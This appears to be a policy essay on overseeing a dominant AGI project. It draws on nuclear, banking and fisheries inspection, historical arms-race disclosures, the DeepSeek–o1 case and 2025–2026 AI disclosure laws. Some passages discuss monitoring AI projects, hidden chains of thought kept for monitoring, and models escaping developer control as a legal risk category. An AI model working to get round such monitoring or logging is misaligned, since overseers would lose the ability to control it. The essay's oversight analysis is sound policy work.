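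The commissioners made a larger change on 25 March 2026. Together with earlier measures and planned changes to security inspections, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Every plant keeps at least two residents. But under the NRC instructions, the team that checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems will lose two members, visit only once every three years and examine less. Residents will also help with engineering inspections and fill gaps elsewhere, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains.

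The NRC argues that plants have become safer, and the inspections it dropped had found few problems. Some of those inspections were probably a waste of time. But inspections can also find little because they deter carelessness or because inspectors look in the wrong place. The residents at Davis-Besse needed more help from specialists, so reducing the visiting team is harder to justify than cutting routine checks. It is too early to see any effect of the cuts on safety.

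Posts have also been hard to fill. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, though this was an improvement. The NRC's measure of whether residents get varied experience, which is meant to protect their objectivity, was red. The agency blamed that year's government shutdown and expected the measure to recover.

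### Deference at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York

Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators, check whether a bank could survive losses and whether its managers understand its risks. At the largest American banks, dedicated teams of examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question executives throughout the year. An examiner can, with her superiors' approval, issue a formal criticism that the bank must address. Her findings and the bank's ratings are confidential by law.

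After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. His 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who were afraid to contradict their bosses and waited for consensus before acting. They also deferred to the banks, partly because they relied on the banks' goodwill for information. One person told Beim of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks. If that is typical, a limit of five or ten years on an inspector's posting comes far too late. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to disagree.

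Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding, and the New York Fed fired her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, parts of which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman transaction legal but shady, and the team then raises it with the bank only timidly.

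The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and the courts rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings are still good evidence of how examiners talked about the bank when they thought they were speaking privately. But they cover only one team and were selected by someone in a dispute with her employer, so they can't show how common the problem was.

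An observer in an AGI project would depend on its staff in much the same way. If the project can choose how much to explain, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A fixed right of access to logs and code would reduce that dependence, though she would still need engineers to tell her which parts matter.

### Warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks.

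The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank collapsed before they had finished. A separate agreement that would have required the bank to fix other weaknesses had been in preparation since August 2022.

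Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also a policy change under his predecessor that had pushed supervisors to gather more evidence before acting. He wanted stricter rules, so he had a motive to emphasise the policy change, but the delays were long whether or not he was right about their cause. Investors and depositors might have put pressure on the managers, but the supervisors' criticisms were confidential, so they did not know how many were outstanding. Publishing the criticisms, however, might have started the run earlier. An AGI project's members could avoid this dilemma by publishing only the number and age of overdue warnings.

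American regulators have since moved towards criticising banks less often. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30%. Two other bank regulators proposed limiting formal criticism mostly to practices that could cause a bank serious financial harm. This approach has some merit, because many of the findings at Silicon Valley Bank concerned governance and internal processes, while the most dangerous risk received too little attention. But stricter criteria for criticism could also delay warnings about such a risk.

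### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Comparing closely watched banks with lightly watched ones can make supervision look harmful when it helps, because supervisors choose which banks to watch. Suppose risky banks have a 10% chance of failing under light supervision and a 5% chance under close supervision, while safe banks have a 1% chance either way. If supervisors closely watch only the risky banks, 5% of closely watched banks fail and 1% of the others do. Close supervision then appears to make failure five times as likely, even though it halved the risky banks' chance of failing.

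*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) reduces this bias by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Records of supervisors' working hours show that the largest banks in each of the 12 districts get extra attention. A bank that ranks near the top in a district of small banks may therefore get more supervision than a similar bank of the same size in a district with several much larger banks. The paper treats the difference in rank within each matched pair as a source of extra supervision unrelated to risk.

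The top-ranked banks had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less when the industry did badly, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that supervision reduced risk at little cost to the banks. However, matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, and the very largest banks have no close match in another district. The study also covers extra hours of supervision of any kind, so it can't show what the permanent presence of inspectors adds.

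Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a regional office that supervised savings institutions and moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisors resigned instead of moving. Examinations became rarer, and the institutions in its region took more risks and failed more often than those elsewhere. The loss of supervision had nothing to do with how risky the institutions were, which makes the result more convincing. But the office lost experienced people as well as examination hours, and the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

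No such comparison is possible with a single AGI project. Many reported problems may mean that the project is dangerous or that its observers are good, and an absence of reports may mean that it is safe or that the observers have been captured. The members could learn more by planting a few harmless faults, such as an unauthorised entry in an access log, and counting how many the observers find and report.

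### Fishing trips with and without observers

Fisheries regulators put observers on boats to record what crews catch and what they throw back. Observers usually cover only some trips, so regulators use those trips to estimate what happened on the rest. In a study of Canadian fisheries, Benoît and Allard (2009) distinguished two reasons these estimates can be wrong. Observers may end up on unusual trips (a deployment effect), or a crew may fish differently because an observer is aboard (an observer effect).

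The error can be large. If observers cover 20% of trips and crews throw back 5% of their catch on those trips but 15% on the others, regulators will estimate 5%. The true figure is 13% if all trips catch the same amount.

*Evaluating the Observer Effect for the Northeast U.S. Groundfish Fishery* (Demarest, 2019) compared trips that the same boat made close together, with and without an observer, which removes most differences between boats and seasons. Crews tended to make shorter trips and bring back less fish when an observer was aboard. One plausible reason is that they avoided areas with species for which they had little quota. The study could not measure what crews threw back on the unobserved trips, so it shows that behaviour changed but not how much illegal discarding took place.

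Alaska dealt with the deployment effect first. Many medium-sized boats there used to have to carry an observer on 30% of their fishing days, and owners could largely choose which days. Since 2013 the government has randomly assigned observers to trips by boats with partial coverage, and paid for them through a fee on landed fish. This resembles the arrangement that worked in the Gujarat audit experiment. Owners can no longer choose which trips are observed, but a crew still knows when an observer is aboard.

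Continuous recording deals with that problem better. New Zealand officials said in 2024 that after cameras were installed on inshore fishing boats, crews reported about 3.5 times as many albatross captures and nearly seven times as many dolphin captures as before. The increase probably came mostly from crews recording accidents that somebody might now see on video. An AGI project could log nearly everything its staff ask the models to do, at a much lower cost than covering every fishing trip. The observers would then need to make sure that nobody could switch off the logging or work on machines it didn't cover.

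### Remedies for blindness, silence and delay

Regulators have tried different remedies for each kind of failure, and an AGI project would make some of them harder to use.

| Failure | Remedies tried | Difficulty with a single AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| The observer misses or misunderstands a problem | Training, visiting specialists, off-hours visits, full recording | Few outsiders understand the newest systems |
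| The observer keeps quiet | Rotation, limits on jobs and investments, a second team | There is no similar site to move to |
| Superiors act too late | Fixed triggers for stronger measures | The trigger may measure the wrong thing |

Rotating inspectors guards against capture but loses experience. A new inspector at Davis-Besse might have asked why the coolers needed so much cleaning, or might have taken longer to find out that they needed it. In an AGI project, observers could move between teams every year or so and spend time at the outside body between postings. Staggering the moves would keep an experienced observer in each team.

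Higher pay can reduce inspectors' temptation to please a future employer. American bank regulators pay more than most of the civil service, and since 2004 federal law has barred senior examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently examined. The NRC forbids certain staff to own shares in nuclear companies, but its inspector general says 11 employees recently reported having owned some. In the completed investigations, the inspector general found no evidence that these employees had worked substantially on matters involving those companies. An AGI project could offer former observers far more than a regulator pays, so a one-year ban would be weak protection.

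There is better evidence for adding a second team with a different employer. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so neither side can choose the easier years. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did at the same banks. It found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Concern for the local economy explained more of the difference. Observers from the country that hosts an AGI project might similarly excuse risks because the project brings jobs and power, even if they never intend to work for it. Alternating them with observers from other members would make that leniency visible.

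Fixed triggers are supposed to stop superiors from delaying. A 1991 law requires American regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below set levels. But Silicon Valley Bank looked well capitalised until shortly before it failed, because its official capital ratio ignored most of the losses on its bonds. The NRC increases inspections when a plant's colour-coded results worsen, but Davis-Besse had only green results until workers found the hole. An AGI project's members could set triggers based on how long warnings have gone unresolved, as well as on test scores. For example, if the project had not answered a serious warning within two weeks, the outside body would have to decide publicly whether the work could continue.

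## How rivals reacted when a leading project revealed or hid its progress

Rivals will read whatever a dominant AI project publishes, and they will probably also learn some of what it tells only its observers. Their response depends partly on what they learn.

| The rival learns | It might speed up because | It might slow down because |
|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | It stops doubting and invests | The result is alarming enough to make it want an agreement |
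| How to achieve the result | It can skip most of the search | The method turns out to cost more than it can afford |
| How far ahead or behind it is | It fears losing, and rushes or gambles | It finds that it can't win, or that nobody is chasing it |

Historians and researchers can trace a rival's response in only a handful of cases. In most of them, the rival had several sources of information, so the effect of any one disclosure is hard to isolate.

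### The German bomb programme that the Allies feared

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, the Germans were also known to have begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, used in reactors, after Allied attacks. But by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme.

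The Allies didn't know this, so they spent about two more years racing a competitor that had largely dropped out. Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out what the Germans had done. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found revealing papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him later calling them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

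The discovery barely affected the Manhattan Project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had no bomb, but almost nobody followed him. By then the factories were running and the United States was still fighting Japan. The news might have mattered more in 1942, before most of the money was spent. However, the Allies would hardly have believed a German announcement, and Goudsmit credited his success to arriving before anyone could remove or alter the documents. An AI project that wanted to reassure a rival would also need to provide evidence that is hard to fake, before the rival had built its data centres.

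The Allies kept their own programme secret from Germany more successfully. In August 1945, ten German scientists interned at Farm Hall, a bugged English country house, heard about the bombing of Hiroshima. Some of them refused at first to believe it. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, at first greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need, but worked out a roughly correct theory in about a week. The newspapers contained a few technical hints, and Heisenberg may have known more than he first said, but the most important thing he had learned was that somebody had succeeded.

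Allied secrecy was also a clue to the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet intelligence was already reporting this. Soviet scientists later learned about methods from Fuchs and the Smyth Report. An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing on a promising subject might also alert its rivals.

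### The missile gap and the Gilpatric speech

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. Americans worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Air Force analysts claimed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, while CIA analysts thought it had a dozen at most. It had only four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the country, but the Air Force could always argue that the missiles were in the parts the planes had missed.

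President Dwight Eisenhower trusted the photographs enough to resist demands for a much larger missile programme. He couldn't publicly explain why without revealing the flights, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. A government reassured by confidential reports from an AGI project could likewise struggle to calm a frightened public that hadn't seen them.

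Satellites then photographed much more Soviet territory. According to the CIA booklet *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kennedy, by then president, learned from intelligence estimates in September 1961 that the missile gap was a myth. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that Pentagon officials had concluded as early as February or March that the United States was ahead. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters the same, which embarrassed the White House. The administration later began to advertise its lead, most prominently in a speech by Gilpatric on 21 October 1961. He said that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

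Gilpatric's speech showed Khrushchev that the Americans knew how few long-range missiles he had and were willing to say so publicly, so he could no longer bluff. About seven months later he decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. He had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could reach much of the United States, roughly doubling the number of Soviet missiles able to do so. The timing and the military logic make it plausible that the speech helped prompt the decision.

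But Khrushchev had other motives. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a fundamental one was his belief that Kennedy was weak, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and their meeting in Vienna, both in 1961. He also wanted to prevent another invasion, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. In his memoirs he mentions both protecting Cuba and evening up the balance of power. He would have had a reason to act even if nobody had announced that he was behind, so the speech probably strengthened a motive he already had, though how much is unknown.

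A rival's action can look like a response to a disclosure even when it was planned earlier. Nine days after Gilpatric spoke, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded, but Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech.

Soviet exaggeration may also have contributed to the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* argues that the missile-gap myth raised tensions and contributed to the American decision to station missiles in Europe. Those in Turkey became one of Khrushchev's grievances. The United States also kept expanding its forces after learning that it was ahead, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman intercontinental missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviet Union planned to build. Satellite photographs could show finished missiles but not these plans. This supports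 disclosing an AGI project's future training runs as well as its current capabilities, although McNamara was explaining a build-up he had overseen.

### What DeepSeek could have learned from OpenAI

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) revealed that the company had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. It also showed that results improved steadily with more of this training and with more reasoning per question. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 45% for the public preview and about 10% for OpenAI's previous model.

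OpenAI's announcement did not include the training data or the algorithm. The company published a few sample chains of thought but hid the rest from users, partly for "competitive advantage" and partly so that it could monitor the model's unedited reasoning. Competitors therefore learned that the approach worked, and roughly what it was, but not how to carry it out.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after the announcement and the full model, R1, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, about the same as the version of o1 then available. DeepSeek published the model's weights and a detailed account of the method, including approaches that failed.

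Much of the method was DeepSeek's own. Its researchers had introduced the main algorithm in early 2024, months before o1. For each question the model writes a group of answers, a program checks them, and each answer's score is compared with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes four answers, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the correct one more likely. Earlier methods needed a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate these advantages. DeepSeek applied the algorithm to a large model it had just built, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human-written examples of reasoning.

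The announcement probably helped DeepSeek most by giving it confidence. DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models brought no meaningful improvement, and it succeeded only after moving to larger ones. A team that knew o1 worked would have had more reason to continue after those failures. The paper doesn't date the experiments, so this is a guess, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim. International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI?* quotes him as writing that it is "(relatively) easy to copy" something that one knows works, though he had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, also announced a model with comparable scores that January, so either the announcement helped both companies or both were already close.

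It is harder to say what DeepSeek took from the answers of OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). A later version of DeepSeek's paper acknowledges that the web pages DeepSeek used for training included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says the company did not deliberately add such answers in the final stage of the base model's training.

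To show that reinforcement learning worked without o1's reasoning, DeepSeek also used it to train a small model that had been released the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for an ordinary version. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach reasoning by itself, but it doesn't establish where all of R1's abilities came from, because R1 was a much larger model with different training data.

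DeepSeek's results suggest why OpenAI hid the chains of thought. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model on R1's answers, including the reasoning, and it solved 72.6% of the AIME problems. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47%. A rival that can read a model's full reasoning may therefore gain a lot without knowing how the developer trained that model. A dominant project could reduce this risk by publishing test scores and letting only its observers read the reasoning.

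After R1, Altman promised a new version within weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta's next open model would retake the lead. Altman's promise is weak evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's schedule, because the company had already said in December that it expected to release o3-mini around the end of January. OpenAI responded more clearly in February, when it began showing users more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning. R1 had displayed its reasoning in full, and a company with no close competitor would not have felt pressure to match it.

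### Why the four-month lag does not measure disclosure

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as R1, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

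How far open models lag depends on the test. In figures from autumn 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking ability and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may exaggerate the lag, because the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

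None of these figures isolates the effect of disclosure. A developer with the same resources as the leader could be four months behind because it started four months later, even if it learned nothing from the leader. Another with far fewer resources could be two years behind on its own, but reduce that to four months by copying what the leader revealed. Hiring, theft, published research and better chips can shorten the lag too. Epoch also compares models that developers have made available. If a leader uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, an open model released four months after that release is ten months behind.

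OpenAI disclosed very little about how it built GPT-4, and open models took more than a year to match it, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. OpenAI described the general approach behind o1, and R1 arrived about four months later, although it did not fully catch up on that essay's own test of unusual machine-learning tasks. But matching GPT-4 required an enormous training run, whereas developers could add reasoning to an existing model for much less, and investment had grown in the meantime. OpenAI's greater openness about o1 may have helped rivals respond faster, but two cases can't show how much.

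### When each effect was strongest

Learning that something was possible seems to have mattered most when a rival already had nearly everything else it needed. DeepSeek had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and enough chips, while Heisenberg, in captivity, could build nothing. A dominant project could therefore announce a breakthrough more safely if its nearest rival still lacked the chips or a comparable model. Learning how to do it mattered more to rivals already committed to the work, such as the Soviet bomb programme or the developers who adopted DeepSeek's published method. Beliefs about who was ahead most affected states hostile to each other, which feared that falling behind would expose them to attack or blackmail.

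There is less evidence that information can calm a race. The best examples are Eisenhower's restraint and the American and Soviet agreement to limit missiles once each side could count the other's by satellite. In both cases, a government relied on what it had seen for itself, not on what its rival chose to tell it. The Americans also got good news from the Strasbourg papers and the 1961 satellite photographs, but they kept building. No leader in these cases voluntarily revealed its progress and then saw a rival slow down.

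This evidence comes from the German and Soviet bomb programmes, the missile gap and one commercial contest between AI developers. None of these cases involved a leader that had both a secure lead and AI that sped up its own research. They are also well known because they ended dramatically. A disclosure that reassured a rival might have left little trace, since historians are less likely to write about missiles that a government decided not to build. The disclosures of 2026 are too recent to supply the missing evidence. In November, Anthropic revealed that its research had sped up but withheld the causes to avoid helping competitors, and it isn't yet clear whether the announcement alone will help them catch up.

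## Rules on what must be disclosed to members, regulators and the public

Several governments already require AI developers to tell regulators things that they needn't tell the public. Older laws require similar disclosure to legislators who oversee secret programmes, and to states that share a research project. None of these rules was designed for a project without rivals, so they would leave gaps if a government applied them to one.

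### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

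The law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved.

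Separately, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only officials with a specific need may read these summaries, and the public can't request them. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft described a duty to publish such assessments, so legislators moved them out of public view, whether deliberately or not.

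New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The table compares the three laws with the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

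| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Public receives | Framework, and a report at each release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to limit serious risks |
| Regulator learns about internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | As in New York | Nothing, if the use is purely internal |
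| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. But they count the theft of model weights as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report that a foreign government had quietly copied its best model. The other members of an AI consortium would probably want to know about such a theft sooner than almost anything else.

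Developers also choose what to redact from the documents they publish, and nobody has to approve the redactions beforehand. They may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information is missing and why, and keep the original for five years, which would help an attorney general who later sued.

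In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds the same weakness in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The developer would write the report and choose the redactions, while the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Khan recommends giving a regulator the unredacted version and appointing someone to settle disputes about redactions. This would be a modest but valuable change to the state laws.

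The state fines are too small to influence a large company. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the European rule, but only $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. The states also gave their regulators few ways to act on what they learn. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that a government might discover an imminent catastrophe through a developer's reports and still lack the legal authority to respond.

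### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that developers put on the European market, with stricter duties for the most capable models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. Developers can usually predict this before training ends, so the requirement is one of the few existing rules that could give outsiders advance notice of a very large training run.

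The code of practice gives more detail. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

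The Commission can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate serious risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including the source code. If the risk is serious enough, it can restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market.

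This power is much stronger than any the three states have, but it depends on the developer wanting to sell something in Europe. The Act doesn't normally cover a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes, and it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A dominant project could therefore avoid most of the Act by using its best models only internally.

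### Auditors in Illinois, in Congress and in the White House accord

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes and any other material reasonably necessary. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, similar to managed access in chemical plants.

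The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything. This matters more because the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient that auditors had in Gujarat.

California has considered other ways to organise auditors. An early version of SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies could have withdrawn certification from models that didn't meet their requirements, and would have reported to the legislature every year. But each applicant would have assessed its own independence from the industry. A later version of the bill became law in 2026. Another bill, AB 1405, which the state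 Assembly passed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it.

In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, as part of a larger package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The requirements would depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

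The draft that preceded the bill improved on Illinois in one respect, because licensed reviewers would have judged whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it. The reviewers would have sent their audits to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. OpenAI has endorsed independent audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026)).

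One risk is that Congress will displace the state laws before it has a working replacement. Saxena reports, citing the office of co-sponsor Lori Trahan, that the bill would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal matters. Khan's warning about OpenAI's proposal applies here too. Congress can cancel state laws immediately, but licensing reviewers and agreeing on tests could take years.

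Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test the most powerful models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A separate Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could tell the board about matters that managers would rather keep quiet. But the accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

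### What a few briefed legislators can do

American law also sets different levels of disclosure to legislators. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees of both houses "fully and currently informed", the same standard that the 1946 Atomic Energy Act set for the atomic programme. For a covert action, the president must normally approve the operation in writing and report it to the committees before it begins.

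In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. Since 2010, the president has had to explain the restriction in writing and give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either let those members see the full authorisation or explain why access must stay restricted.

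Critics argue that the eight can do little with what they hear. They usually can't bring staff or consult colleagues, and revealing the secret could end their access or their careers. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that, without technical or legal advice, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy and released it after the press exposed the programme more than two years later.

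Legislators who hear of a programme can try to stop its funding, but the programme may find money elsewhere. In the 1980s Congress banned aid to rebels in Nicaragua, but White House officials secretly raised money from other sources, partly by selling arms to Iran. President Reagan ordered the CIA not to tell the congressional intelligence committees about the arms sales, and they found out about ten months later. An AI project that earned its own revenue would be at least as hard to control through its budget.

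The committees might not hear about a dominant AI project, because the law concerns intelligence activities. A company's research wouldn't qualify, and the government could place a national programme in a department that reports to other committees. A new law would need to name the committee that receives the reports and give its members cleared technical staff. The 180-day rule would be worth copying, but with a much shorter limit.

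### How the partners in ITER share inventions

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a useful model for a consortium. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Their 2006 agreement commits them to share the information they produce as widely as appropriate. A member owns what it invents for the project, but must give the others a free licence to use the invention in publicly funded fusion research. If another member wants to use it in commercial fusion, the owner must offer terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else.

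The disclosure rules give stronger protection to confidential information that a member had before it joined, and they don't require any member to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls. The United States could probably use a similar export-control exception to withhold nearly every valuable method from an AI consortium.

ITER's partners share methods because a fusion reactor has little direct military use and commercial fusion is still far away. An AI consortium would have to restrict its training methods to jointly employed examiners. All members could still learn the project's capabilities and plans, and use its finished models under agreed conditions. This would be harder to negotiate than ITER's arrangement, because states that pay for research usually expect to own some of the results.

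The members of ITER also appoint an outside assessor every two years to review its management. The 2013 assessment was severely critical, and the members kept it confidential until *The New Yorker* published a summary in 2014. They appointed a new director-general the following year. A consortium could adopt regular reviews like this, but it should expect a damning report to leak.

### Illustration: a model that triples the speed of AI research

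Suppose an American company is far ahead of its rivals in 2028. On 1 March its staff discover that a new model lets them do three months of AI research in one. They start using it internally at once and plan to release it in the United States and Europe on 1 September. The company complies with all three state laws, has signed the European code, and has foreign partners on terms like ITER's.

| Audience | What they would learn under existing clauses | When |
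|---|---|---|
| State regulators | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which might not mention the speed-up | By about 1 June |
| Illinois auditor | Whether the company followed its own framework | At the next annual audit, perhaps not until 2029 |
| European Commission | That a very large model is coming, then its capabilities and risks | Probably before 1 March, then around 1 September |
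| Foreign partners | The training method, unless export controls forbid it | No fixed date |
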